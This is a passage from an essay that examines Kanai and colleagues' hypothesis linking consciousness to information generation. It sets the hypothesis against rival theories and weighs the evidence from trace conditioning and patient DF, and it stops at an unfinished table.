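The decoder in the example turns one number into four, but the four contain nothing about the strip that the one did not. Anyone who knows the formula can recover *z* from the last pixel alone, since a brightness of 65 means that *z* is (65 − 50) / 15, or 1. This illustrates the data processing inequality. If a code *Z* depends on a scene *X*, and an output *Y* depends only on the code, then:

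*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*)

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that processing can make data easier to work with but can't "create information out of thin air".

Wiese (2020), in *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, considers the objection that "information generation" is a misnomer because decompression only makes a representation more redundant. He replies that the brain, unlike a computer unpacking a zip folder, decompresses using a generative model that contains knowledge of its own. For example, an intention to move is a compact representation, and the predicted sights and sensations are the decompressed version. How a movement changes sensation depends on the context, which the model encodes but the intention does not. The prediction can therefore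 contain information that was missing from the intention.

This reply is compatible with the mathematics, because the inequality applies to a system with no other source of information. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) proves that such inequalities hold exactly when a system evolves without an external memory. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a version that limits the gain. When a program processes a string, the result can have more information about another string than the original had, but only by about the length of the program's shortest description. A decoder with millions of learned weights could therefore add a great deal more than a short unpacking program, which can add very little.

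The model adds knowledge of what scenes are usually like. Suppose a code represents only a dog facing left, and the decoder adds a long tail because most dogs in the training data had one. If this dog has no tail, the output is wrong. The model supplies a good guess about the present scene but no new observation of it. Planning is different, because a planner wants to know what would happen if she acted, and the intention to act contains almost none of that information. Wiese's reply is therefore most convincing for imagination and planning, which are the hypothesis's main concern. Even there, some of the context may be a fact about the present, such as whether the cup one intends to lift is full. The brain has to get this fact from the senses, so it is a second part of the code.

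Decoding can also make information usable. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power, and by this measure computation can create information. A brain area that responds to patterns of brightness but can't apply the decoder's formula could use the four brightnesses but not the number 1. This may be the best justification for the word "generation", since Kanai and colleagues want to explain how the brain keeps sensory information in a flexible, usable form. But unpacking a zip folder also makes its contents usable by programs that can't read the compressed file, so an ordinary computer generates information in this sense too.

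Randomness creates information in another sense. According to *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), information arises whenever one message can turn into several different ones. A decoder that adds random variation to its output creates information in this sense, and so does a television showing static. The new information is unrelated to anything earlier in the chain.

A decoder can even learn to generate realistic data without using the latent variable. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) show in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* that the average KL term sets an upper limit on how much information the latent variables carry about the input. They built a small artificial dataset in which the true hidden variable shared 0.5 nats with the data, and trained a variational autoencoder on it with the standard objective. The model reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly,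 but its average KL term was only 0.0002 nats, so its latent variable carried almost no information about the input. When they trained the same model with a target of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 and recovered the hidden variable. A system trained the first way could produce a convincing tone unrelated to the one it had just received. It would generate sensory detail but could not use it to give a correct delayed response.

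### Vividness and presence

According to Kanai and colleagues, the same networks produce both imagined and seen faces, but incoming signals guide them when a person is looking at a face. This may explain why people can imagine a red ball as green but can't choose to see it that way. If the brain tried to hold *z* at −1 while the strip was in view, large errors would immediately push *z* back up. With the eyes shut, there would be no such errors, and *z* could stay at −1.

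If the same networks produce both, something else must explain why a real face is more vivid than an imagined one. Kanai and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of detail. An imagined face is specific only up to a point, whereas the signals from a real face let the networks fill in finer features. Kanai and colleagues speculate that this difference also helps people tell what is real from what they are imagining. Dreams seem to be a counterexample, since they are vivid without visual input. The researchers reply that input interferes with imagination while a person is awake, and that during sleep the top-down signals can produce more detail without interruption.

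On this account, sensory input adds detail when it matches what the brain is generating and removes detail when it conflicts. Mental images should therefore become more vivid when a person shuts out sights and sounds. If mental images in a dark, silent room were still much fainter than dreams, the lack of conflicting input could not fully explain why dreams are more vivid.

The account also needs a measure of detail, which Kanai and colleagues do not provide. A decoder outputs the same number of pixels whether the picture is sharp or blurred, so the number of values cannot measure detail. Kanai's slides describe the output of variational autoencoders as "blurry". Detail is also a poor guide to what seems real. A viewer may see little detail in a figure in thick fog but have no doubt that someone is there. Dreams fit the account better, because dreamers usually take what they see to be real.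 But Kanai and colleagues concede that people can have vivid hallucinations and still know that nothing is there, so the brain must have other ways of telling what is real.

This account could also include the neuroscientist Anil Seth's proposed explanation, from 2014, of perceptual presence, the feeling that a perceived object is really there. A mug on a table seems to have a back, although only its front is visible. According to Seth, this feeling depends on the brain's knowledge of how the view would change if the viewer moved. Kanai's slides refer to these possibilities as implicit counterfactuals and describe them as "massively parallel" because the brain has them all at once. Planning and imagery involve explicit counterfactuals, which the brain must produce one at a time by running its model. Kanai and colleagues suggest that the many possibilities stored in the model may contribute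 to the richness of experience.

Seth's idea fits awkwardly with theirs. The strip decoder's formulas determine an output for every value of *z*, but the decoder computes only one output at a time. If the outputs it could generate but has not affect what an experience is like, then experience depends partly on what a model could do, and generation alone does not account for it. Kanai seems to have been unsure about this, since he listed "latent capacity" among the implicit counterfactuals with a question mark.

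### Finding the generator in an unknown network

Engineers know which half of a variational autoencoder is the decoder because they built it. Kanai and colleagues admit that it would be hard to tell which part of an arbitrary network of neurons encodes and which part decodes. They call for an intrinsic definition, which the strong version especially needs because whether a system has experiences should not depend on how an observer labels its parts.

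Their one suggestion is to look at the network's shape. The connections in an encoder converge, while those in a decoder spread out from a few dimensions to many. This expansion, they write, "might be the essence of information generation".

But expansion doesn't require a model of anything. A network that copies a single number to a thousand units expands it a thousandfold, and so does an untrained decoder with random weights. Brains also expand information along the bottom-up path, which the hypothesis equates with compression. For example, the primary visual cortex has many more neurons than there are fibres bringing it signals from the eyes.

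Generation also doesn't require expanding a compact code into a larger output. Marino describes normalizing flows, a class of generative model in which every step is reversible and the output has as many dimensions as the input. The network turns random noise into data in one direction and data into noise in the other. Its shape is the same either way, so we cannot tell from its shape when it is generating. Autoregressive models, in their basic form, have no compact code and produce each part of the output from the parts before it.

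Even in a plain decoder, the amount of expansion depends on what one counts. The strip decoder has one input and four outputs, so an observer who counts units finds an expansion from one to four. But *z* fixes all four outputs, so they can vary in only one independent way, and an observer who counts independent ways to vary finds no expansion in this or any other decoder that adds no randomness. Someone outside the system has to choose between these counts, and an intrinsic definition was supposed to avoid that choice.

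A more promising approach might be to look at how the rest of the system uses the output. Wiese argues that a substantial version of the claim must connect information generation with action, and that a variational autoencoder's inability to act may be enough to reject the idea that it is conscious. Kanai and colleagues expect a formal definition to involve repeated offline simulation, which comes close to such a requirement. A variational autoencoder on its own decodes one picture and stops, so it would not meet that definition, although they allow that it may be conscious.

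## Rival views of what simulation has to do with consciousness

In most theories that rival the information generation hypothesis, conscious animals still simulate absent events. These theories differ from the hypothesis on what else an animal needs to be conscious, or on which stage of the process it experiences. On a more radical view, a simulation works just as well when nobody is conscious of it.

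### Whether generating information is enough

Wiese accepts that ordinary conscious experience requires information generation, but he thinks information generation very likely also occurs without consciousness. Kanai and colleagues base the strong version on the observation that non-reflexive behaviour seems to require both consciousness and information generation. Wiese's main objection is that it doesn't follow that the two require each other. Baking bread requires both flour and heat, for example, but neither requires the other.

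Something can have or lack each of the three properties, which makes eight combinations. The two observations exclude three of them, in which something behaves non-reflexively while lacking consciousness, information generation or both. The other five remain possible:

| Behaves non-reflexively | Conscious | Generates information | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A person planning a journey |
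| No | Yes | Yes | A dreamer lying still |
| No | Yes | No | A sleeper who is aware but not dreaming, if this happens |
| No | No | Yes | A variational autoencoder, if it is not conscious |
| No | No | No | A stone |

The argument from delays and planning can't show that networks as simple as an autoencoder are conscious, even if every experiment it cites is sound. To rule out an unconscious autoencoder, the argument would need a further premise, that anything that generates information can behave non-reflexively. The autoencoder is a counterexample to that premise, because it generates information but only outputs pictures and doesn't behave at all.

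Even if every animal that could generate information were also conscious, it would not follow that every act of generating information is conscious. A person might generate a particular image unconsciously while she was conscious of something else.

Wiese gives three reasons of his own for rejecting the claim that generating information is sufficient for consciousness. First, he cites reports of working memory without awareness, though other researchers dispute them. Second, he thinks that describing consciousness as information generation tells us almost nothing, like describing a tomato as coloured without saying that it is red. Some specific way of generating information might be enough for consciousness even though generating information in general is not. Kanai's group could accept this and name the specific way, perhaps the repeated offline simulation that they expect a formal definition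 to involve. Third, Wiese argues that the sufficiency claim distracts researchers from what existing theories have in common. This reason bears on what to study first but not on whether the claim is true.

Wiese instead treats information generation as a "minimal unifying model" of consciousness. In such a model, researchers describe only necessary conditions, in general terms that they can make more specific later, and identify assumptions that existing theories share. Wiese expects every current theory to contain some false assumptions and hopes that the assumptions they share are more likely to be true. He limits the model to what he calls structured consciousness, in which a person experiences things in space and time from a point of view. Simpler experiences that lack this structure, if they occur, may not require information generation, so his model allows for the sleeper who is aware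 but not dreaming.

But the two observations support necessity no better than sufficiency. Wiese makes up for this largely by pointing to agreement among theories, though theorists who read the same experiments can make the same mistake. The agreement is also incomplete. Kanai and colleagues note that integrated information theory, a leading account based on a system's causal structure, does not assume an internal model, which their notion of generation requires.

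Evers, Farisco and Pennartz (2024), in *Assessing the commensurability of theories of consciousness*, compared a limited set of neuroscience theories and found no common denominator that could serve as a minimal unifying model. Theories that were similar in one respect often differed greatly in another. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, adding more theories would probably preserve or increase this variety, and a compromise between them might explain less than the originals do. The ethicist Pär Segerdahl suggested in a blog post that asking probing questions first may be more fruitful than starting by manufacturing uniformity (*a way out of the babylonian confusion of tongues*, 2024).

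Rorot (2021) took up Wiese's idea in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of nine accounts that describe the brain as making predictions, and proposed that precision and complexity form a minimal unifying model for them. Precision is the reliability of a signal or belief, measured as the inverse of its variance. In the earlier example of a strip of four pixels, the brightnesses together counted five times as much as the bell curve, so the estimate was five sixths, or about 0.83. If fog doubled the random variation in each pixel from 10 to 20, the brightnesses would count only 1.25 times as much as the bell curve, and the estimate would fall to about 0.56. Complexity measures how far a belief has to move from prior expectations to fit the input.

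Rorot offers precision management, the weighting of signals by their reliability, as a supplement to information generation. Kanai and colleagues say that the brain keeps generated information in short-term memory, but they do not explain how that information becomes available across the brain. Rorot suggests that the brain could control this availability by giving different weights to perceived and generated information. The two proposals are largely independent, so evidence that refuted one would not necessarily refute the other. Rorot concedes that outside the theories reviewed, it is an open empirical question whether a conscious system must manage precision. Even if it must, the condition excludes very little, because a satellite navigation device can also weigh its signals by their reliability.

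### What a generated representation might have to do

Kanai and colleagues describe their theory as very similar to one by Cyriel Pennartz, one of the three researchers who looked for a common denominator. In 2017 Pennartz argued that consciousness serves deliberate decisions about goals, and that these decisions require the brain to generate representations internally. This kind of account can explain why a decoder is not conscious: it has no goals and doesn't use its pictures to choose anything.

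*The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* proposes in more detail how imagined states could guide action. For example, someone writing at a computer wants tea and notices that her cup is empty. Her brain repeatedly compares the situation she senses with an imagined one in which she is drinking tea, and the differences produce smaller goals, such as filling the kettle. The paper also suggests that deliberate attention, working memory and imagination may all have begun as outward movements that later became internal.

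A goal-directed theory helps explain how people can imagine an action without intending it, since an imagined state would affect behaviour only if the brain treated it as a target. But people also have experiences that serve no goal. A daydreamer may want nothing from the beach she is picturing, and a paralysed patient can see a ceiling he can't act on. To include these experiences, the theory has to say that a conscious representation is one that could guide a choice. It then has to explain what makes a representation available for choices the person isn't making.

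Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, collect statements from proponents of five theories, including the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene on global workspace theory. In his account, many brain areas process information separately and unconsciously. Neurons with long connections can select one piece of that information, amplify it and send it to the other areas, which can then use it for speech, memory or planning. Dehaene calls the sudden onset of this activity ignition and says the resulting pattern stays fairly stable for about 100 to 200 milliseconds. Only one such pattern can occupy the workspace at a time, though it may combine several features, such as a speaker's face and voice.

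Remembering something or doing mental arithmetic can trigger ignition without an external stimulus, so the theory allows for conscious simulation. But it also implies that much of a generative model's knowledge and activity is unconscious. Knowledge stored in connection strengths can't be conscious in that form, and neither can activity that stays within a sensory area. If your visual areas produced a detailed picture of your hand waving, you would not experience it until the workspace broadcast it.

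Dehaene cites an experiment by Pieter Roelfsema's team in which monkeys looked for a dot so faint that they sometimes missed it. Their visual areas responded strongly whether or not they reported seeing the dot, while neurons in the prefrontal cortex ignited only when they reported it. Ignition also occurred when a monkey reported a dot that wasn't there, as the theory predicts if the monkey experienced seeing one. However, the prefrontal activity might only reflect the decision to report a dot.

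The neuroscientist Victor Lamme raises a related objection in the same collection: much of the frontal activity in such experiments accompanies reporting and doing the task, and experience needs only local feedback between sensory areas. His view is closer to that of Kanai's group, who locate information generation in the same feedback, but he thinks the feedback mainly combines separate features into a unified scene. He also admits that his dispute with the workspace theorists is almost a matter of taste, because it depends on which criterion of consciousness one accepts.

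The weak version of the information generation hypothesis and the workspace theory can both be true, because the hypothesis describes how the brain produces a representation and the workspace theory describes how the brain broadcasts it. The strong version contradicts the workspace theory, since it implies that a generated representation is conscious even if the brain never broadcasts it.

Brains that use the same sensory networks for seeing and imagining need more than broadcasting to tell which they are doing. Otherwise, an animal might try to eat imagined food. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring connects consciousness with a mechanism that assesses whether sensory activity reliably reflects the outside world. It is one of the higher-order theories, which hold that a representation is conscious only if the brain also represents or monitors it. In their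 summary of the theories, Mudrik and colleagues call the monitoring state in Lau's version "lean" because it indicates how reliable the sensory representation is without copying its content.

Rorot describes a related model proposed by Stephen Fleming. Above its representations of particular objects, the model has a single variable for whether it is aware of anything. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent chance that nothing is there and divides the rest equally among eight objects. Concluding that nothing is there changes its beliefs by 1 bit, while concluding that there is an apple changes them by 4 bits. Fleming suggests that the larger change corresponds to ignition. Rorot proposes testing this with stimuli whose presence and absence would cause equally large prediction errors. Fleming's model predicts that ignition would then disappear, while a prediction-based version of the workspace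 theory predicts that it would remain as long as the stimuli called for action.

Kanai's group could reply that the amount of detail in a representation makes a separate monitor unnecessary, but a monitor that used other evidence could better explain why a figure in fog seems real. Mental images are a problem for the monitoring theory. People experience them while knowing they are imaginary, so a judgement that something is real can't be necessary for every experience. A defender could say that the monitor makes a representation conscious by classifying it as either real or imagined.

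In *What is it Like to Be a Bot*, Schmidt, Culbertson and colleagues (2021) propose that simulation is one of three conditions a conscious representation must meet. It must be simulated, meaning that it is an internally generated model of the world. It must also be situated, meaning that relationships define everything in it, and structurally coherent, meaning that it captures enough of reality for the agent to act. They call for a suitable balance of the three but don't specify what that would be.

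*The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's theory of unlimited associative learning. They regard eight characteristics as jointly sufficient for minimal consciousness, including broadcasting, temporal depth, goal-directed behaviour and a distinction between self and other, and they take open-ended associative learning as the sign that an animal has all eight. Kanai's group place the origin of consciousness one stage after associative learning, among the Popperian creatures. An animal that learned in this open-ended way but never tried out an action in its head would be conscious according to Ginsburg and Jablonka, but probably not according to the information generation hypothesis.

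### Which part of the process is conscious

On several theories, the brain can run a model of the world, but consciousness lies in a different part of the process. In 2017 Giulio Ruffini proposed the Kolmogorov theory, which connects consciousness with compression. It is named after Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a string of data. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can calculate them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. As Wiese explains it, Ruffini thinks that a conscious brain produces signals that look complex but come from simple models. Those signals should also have a lot in common with the sensory input, so that anyone who knew them could describe the input more briefly.

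Kanai and colleagues take the opposite position, that compression is unconscious and decompression is conscious. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because Ruffini's measure of compression is defined in terms of decompression. A short program counts as a description of pi only because running it produces the digits. The two theories could still differ on whether the program has to run. If having a compact model of the world is enough for consciousness, a brain could be conscious of a scene without reconstructing it in sensory detail, which Kanai's group denies.

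Like Kanai and colleagues, Paul Thagard and Terrence Stewart hold that brains unpack compact representations. In their semantic pointer theory, presented in 2014, these representations are patterns of neural activity that work like symbols and bundle together information from different senses. The brain might unpack the pointer for a dog into its look, its bark and the feel of its fur. It can hold only a few pointers at once, so they compete, and the winners determine what a person is conscious of. Thagard and Stewart think conscious experience depends on this whole process, including the competition, whereas Kanai and colleagues identify it with the unpacking.

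These theories could make different predictions about binocular rivalry. When experimenters show a face to one eye and a house to the other, people usually see one picture at a time, and the two alternate. If the brain fully unpacked both pictures while the person saw only the face, competition rather than unpacking would explain why the house went unseen. Kanai's group could reply that the brain unpacks only the winning picture, and that signals from the other eye are merely encoded. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to find out whether the brain sends detailed predictions about the picture the person doesn't see.

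Active inference is a general framework in which an agent perceives and acts to keep its sensory input close to what its model predicts. To choose a plan, the agent estimates what it would observe if it carried the plan out. It prefers plans whose results are close to what it wants, or that would reduce its uncertainty or improve its model. This is the kind of simulation Kanai's group have in mind, but active inference is not itself a theory of consciousness, because it applies equally to unconscious behaviour.

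Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, conclude that a conscious belief in such a system must change slowly enough, and be precise enough, to inform a choice between alternative plans. When a driver sees a cyclist ahead, the brightness at each point of her visual field changes too quickly to plan with. Her belief that a cyclist is there lasts longer and rules out other possibilities, so she can use it to decide whether to brake or change lanes. On this view, the belief is conscious because it can inform the choice, even if she never makes one.

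Whyte and colleagues emphasise the beliefs a planner relies on, while Kanai's group emphasise the sensory detail a model generates. If a driver's brain quickly simulated a dozen ways of steering and rejected them all, the strong version of the information generation hypothesis implies that she would be conscious of every one. Active inference doesn't obviously imply this, because brief or vague representations of the rejected options would not meet its conditions for consciousness. Whyte and colleagues regard these conditions as necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains, but they take no position on very different systems.

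The requirement that conscious beliefs change slowly leads to an account of sleep. Whyte and colleagues simulated a listener with a two-level model. The lower level tracked individual tones, and the upper level tracked the pattern they formed. To imitate the low noradrenaline of sleep, the researchers made the upper level's expectations about what follows what less precise. The model's response to a broken pattern almost disappeared, while its response to a change of tone remained, as in recordings from sleeping people. The match is weak evidence because they designed the simulation to reproduce those recordings. They acknowledge that the simulation doesn't by itself explain why people lose consciousness. They also suggest that dreams are strange because the brain's expectations about how one situation leads to another become imprecise. This complements the attempt by Kanai's group to explain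 why dreams are vivid.

Whyte and colleagues make a riskier prediction about perception. A person who is about to move her eyes to a stimulus should become conscious of it sooner than of an equally strong one she isn't about to look at. The INTREPID project is testing active inference, integrated information theory and Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism in an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of competing theories agree on experiments together. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) compare the three theories in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*. Confirming Whyte and colleagues' prediction would suggest that planned action affects perception, but it would provide little evidence about whether imagining a future requires consciousness.

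### Whether consciousness adds anything

The philosopher David Rosenthal argued in 2008 that consciousness has little or no function. In his view, thoughts and intentions are useful because of their content and their connections with other states, and being conscious adds little. For example, an intention to make coffee gets you to the kitchen because of its content. If an unconscious intention with the same content would also have got you there, then consciousness made no difference.

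Rosenthal's claim is easier to test than the view that experience has no physical effects. If experience had no effects, it could not cause people to report it, so no report could be evidence for or against that view. Rosenthal's claim would gain support if people planned equally well with and without awareness of the representations they were using. A convincing experiment would have to keep the representations the same, but the usual ways of preventing awareness may also weaken them.

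Predictive coding theories are sometimes read as supporting the view that consciousness has no function. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* describes them as treating consciousness as a by-product of the brain's inferences. But a by-product can still be useful, as when drivers use an engine's waste heat to warm the car.

The best reply to Rosenthal is to name something that a representation can do only when it is conscious. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* contains such an argument. Early stages of perception can represent many incompatible possibilities at once, such as a range of angles at which a line might be tilted. A planner who kept them all open would soon face too many combinations. In the earlier example of two choices at each of ten steps, considering three interpretations of the situation at every step would raise the number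 of sequences from 1,024 to more than 60 million. Conscious perception usually presents a single interpretation, which makes planning manageable.

This argument shows that planners benefit from settling on one interpretation, but a brain might do that unconsciously. A chess program simplifies its task in the same way when it considers only the most likely reply to each move. Workspace theorists have a more direct answer, since they think that becoming conscious is the same thing as becoming available to many parts of the brain, which is plainly useful. Rosenthal could accept that availability is useful but deny that it is consciousness, and the disagreement would again be about what "consciousness" means.

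Another possible function of consciousness is reality monitoring. According to Kanai and colleagues, several authors have suggested that conscious experience helps an agent distinguish the real present from other possibilities. An agent that simulates the future especially needs this, because it must not mistake a plan that succeeds in simulation for one it has carried out.

Under the strong version of the information generation hypothesis, consciousness and counterfactual information generation are the same thing, so consciousness has whatever function generation has, and it makes no sense to ask what consciousness adds to it. The weak version is more vulnerable to evidence, because the prediction that Kanai's group attach to it would fail if people could do tasks that require internally generated representations just as well without awareness.

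### The factual questions

Some of these disagreements depend on definitions, but evidence could help settle others.

| Question | What a positive answer would mean |
|---|---|
| Can people respond after a delay, or choose by simulating outcomes, without awareness? | The tasks do not require consciousness, which would favour Rosenthal's view. |
| Can the brain generate a detailed image that the person does not experience? | The strong version is false, and something like broadcasting, competition or monitoring may be missing. |
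| Can someone have an experience without generating any information? | Generation is not necessary for all consciousness, though it might still be for Wiese's structured consciousness. |
| Can an image seem more or less real while its detail stays the same? | The brain does not judge reality by detail alone, which would support a separate monitor. |
| Do people become conscious of a stimulus sooner when they are about to look at it? | Planned action affects conscious perception, as Whyte and colleagues predict. |

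The question about unexperienced images is especially hard. Suppose researchers found detailed feedback in the visual areas of a person who said she saw nothing. Dehaene would conclude that the image was unconscious, while Lamme could say that she experienced it but could not report it.

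## Whether delay and planning require consciousness

In his 2017 slides, under the heading "Consciousness is for bridging a temporal gap", Kanai listed two findings, one from trace conditioning and one from the patient DF. The 2019 paper still relies on both, but later experiments have weakened them. Researchers have also reported delayed responses to stimuli that people say they never saw, and brain activity in resting animals that appears to simulate routes.

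### Trace conditioning

In eyeblink conditioning, a person hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye. After enough repetitions, the person blinks at the tone, just before the puff arrives. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff begins, so there is no gap between them, despite the name. In trace conditioning, the tone stops first, and the puff follows after a silence, usually of half a second to a second.

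Everyone in these experiments consciously hears the tone and feels the puff. By "awareness", researchers mean knowing that the tone predicts the puff, which they usually measure with a questionnaire. The experiments therefore compare people who noticed this connection with people who did not.

Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) played volunteers two sounds, only one of which came before the puff. In the trace version, only volunteers who had noticed this rule learned to blink selectively at the right sound. In the delay version, noticing it made no difference. A figure from the experiment, which Clark reproduces in *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*, shows small groups of three to seven volunteers, plus four amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for new memories of events. The amnesic patients learned normally in the delay version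 but failed in the trace version. Clark and Squire concluded that "trace conditioning requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge" (quoted in *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*).

The amnesic patients' failure to learn is a problem for Kanai's group. The patients were awake and heard the tone, and people with this kind of amnesia can usually hold something in mind for a few seconds. If consciousness of the tone were enough to bridge a one-second gap, they should have learned. They could not build up lasting knowledge over many trials, so their failure is better evidence about memory than about consciousness.

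A correlation between awareness and learning also does not show which causes the other. A volunteer might notice the rule because she has caught herself blinking. Clark and Squire tried to settle this in *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999) by controlling awareness. They explained the rule to some people and gave others a demanding second task to stop them from noticing it. The second task prevented trace conditioning but not delay conditioning. But a demanding task also takes up attention and working memory, so people might have failed to learn because they were too busy to keep the tone in mind, rather than because they were unaware of the rule.

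Another experiment from the same laboratory used a single tone and 20 people in each condition. Awareness scores correlated with blinking at 0.49 in the trace version and −0.13 in the delay version. The argument depends on the difference between these correlations. With groups this small, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time even if the true correlations were equal (*p* ≈ 0.052 on a standard test).

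One of the laboratory's experiments separated what people expected from what repetition had taught them. The puff followed the tone on about half of the trials, in an irregular order that included runs of up to four. After several puffs in a row, people increasingly expected the next tone to pass without one, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy, whereas an automatic association should have grown stronger over the same run. Blinks followed people's expectations in trace conditioning but not in delay conditioning. The trace result fits the information generation hypothesis because it suggests that a prediction about an absent event drove the response. However, according to *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning*, people can deliberately produce blinks that look like conditioned ones. Some volunteers in the trace version may simply have shut their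 eyes when they expected a puff, which would explain why they had to know the rule.

Other laboratories have had trouble finding the contrast at all. Lovibond and colleagues reported the largest of these attempts in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* (2013). They tested 166 students, 82 in a delay version and 84 in a trace version with a one-second gap. In both versions, the puff came 1.25 seconds after the start of the tone. To hide the rule, they told the students that the experiment was about hearing and had them match the loudness of each tone to that of a spoken letter. They also mixed in puffs without tones and trials on which nothing happened.

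Afterwards, 114 students answered at least four of five questions about the rule correctly, and 52 did not. The students who knew the rule showed stronger conditioning, both with and without a gap. The others blinked slightly more with the tone than without it, but this difference disappeared under a stricter definition of unawareness, which suggests that the first definition had included some students who partly knew the rule. The researchers could also estimate from button presses when 79 of the students worked out the rule, and these students' blinks became clearly more selective after that point.

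Lovibond's group later controlled awareness without distracting anyone. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016) interleaved two reaction-time tasks so that a picture from one predicted a puff in the other. Everyone had to attend to the pictures, yet many people missed the connection, and those people did not learn to blink selectively. In the same experiment, telling people about the connection greatly increased both awareness and selective blinking. This is better evidence than the distraction experiment that knowledge matters, although an instructed person can also blink on purpose.

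Reviews of the wider literature support Lovibond's side. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, he and David Shanks argued in 2002 that studies claiming conditioning without awareness had measured awareness inadequately. Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard concluded from a 2020 meta-analysis of 41 fear-conditioning studies that there was no convincing evidence for learning without awareness. They found that better-designed studies were less likely to report such learning, and they saw signs of publication bias.

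These results are compatible with the claim that trace conditioning requires awareness, since they don't show that people can learn across a gap without it. But if people also need awareness when the tone and the puff overlap, the need to bridge a silence cannot explain why they need it. Kanai's group could reply that an expected puff is itself an absent event, in delay conditioning as much as in trace conditioning. The hypothesis would then cover Lovibond's results, but the group would have to give up the 2019 paper's argument that overlapping events can become linked automatically.

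Whether an animal needs the hippocampus seems to depend on the difficulty of the task as well as its timing, so the gap itself may not be what makes the hippocampus necessary. In *Reevaluating the Role of the Hippocampus in Delay Eyeblink Conditioning* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2013), guinea pigs with a damaged or temporarily silenced hippocampus learned normally when a loud tone overlapped with the puff, but slowly when the tone was soft.

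### Learning across a gap in patients, sleepers and insects

If trace conditioning requires consciousness, it could be used to test for consciousness in patients who cannot speak or follow instructions. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues tried this in 2009 with patients in vegetative and minimally conscious states. Some patients learned to anticipate a puff of air that came after a gap, including some who had shown no behavioural sign of awareness, while healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol did not. The researchers suggested that the patients who learned might retain some conscious processing, but someone who doubts that trace conditioning requires consciousness can just as well conclude that they learned without it. Learning also predicted recovery, which slightly favours the researchers' interpretation, but a healthier brain might both learn and recover better, whether or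 not the patient was conscious during the test.

Sleep is a harder case for the hypothesis. In 2012 Anat Arzi and colleagues played tones to sleeping people and, after a gap, released pleasant or unpleasant smells. People sniff pleasant smells more deeply, even when asleep. The sleepers began to sniff differently in response to the tones alone, and still did so after waking, without knowing that they had learned anything. A defender could say that they were dimly conscious of the tones, perhaps in a dream, and forgot. But Clark and Squire thought trace conditioning required knowing that one stimulus predicts the other, and the sleepers didn't know this when they woke. Either Clark and Squire's conclusion doesn't extend to sniffing, or people can acquire that knowledge in sleep and lose it by morning.

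Dhruv Grover and colleagues reported in 2022 that fruit flies can also learn to associate a visual pattern with a punishment that comes after a gap, and that activity in a small set of neurons persists during the gap. Distracting the flies disrupted the learning. Kanai's group could take this as a sign that flies select and keep information much as people do, and accept that flies may be conscious. But the persistent activity may only store information, and until someone rules that out, trace conditioning is not a test of information generation in any species.

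### Patient DF

The patient DF suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, which damaged the lateral occipital cortex on both sides of her brain. She sees colour and texture normally but has great trouble telling shapes and orientations apart. She could post a card through a slot but could not match the slot's angle when she held the card some distance away, as *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* describes. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner explained this by dividing vision into a dorsal stream, which guides action, and a ventral stream, which supports perception and was damaged in DF. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, call her case key evidence for the theory. On their account, the dorsal stream works in real time and keeps almost no memory, so any delayed action must rely on the ventral stream.

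In a 1994 experiment by Goodale and colleagues, DF looked at an object, the researchers took it away, and two seconds later she reached out and pretended to pick it up. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* reports that her grip was no longer related to the object's size, whereas healthy people's still was after 30 seconds. Kanai and colleagues cite this experiment but describe DF's failure after a delay as a failure to reach the slot, although the experiment did not involve a slot.

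The experiment introduced a delay and removed the object at the same time, so either could have caused DF's failure. Schenk (2012), in *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF*, tested the effect of removing the object from where she reached, without adding a delay. DF saw an object in a mirror throughout, but on some trials there was nothing where her hand arrived. Her grip fell to chance on those trials. Milner and Goodale's group disagreed with Schenk about why touch helps her, and found that she grasped normally even when the object she felt never changed size. But both sides accept that DF does badly when there is nothing to touch, so the 1994 result can't show that the delay caused her failure.

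Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, gave DF the letter-posting task with a delay, which they say nobody had done before. She and ten healthy women of about her age looked at a slot for 1.5 seconds through goggles that could turn cloudy. In the hardest condition, the goggles then turned cloudy for three seconds before a tone signalled them to move, and stayed cloudy until they had finished. DF posted the card successfully every time. Her errors in the card's angle, measured two centimetres before it reached the slot so that she could not correct it by touch, were no larger than the other women's. She did far worse than they did when she had to match the angle beside the slot, in full view.

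In a second experiment, Hesse and Schenk replaced the slot with a white bar on a screen. The card now always hit the screen, so participants could not judge their accuracy by touch. In some conditions the goggles blocked everything, and in others only the bar vanished while the screen and the participant's hand stayed visible. The table shows how far DF's average error was from that of the ten other women, in units of those women's standard deviation, calculated from the published statistics.

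| What remained visible | No delay before moving | Three-second delay |
|---|---|---|
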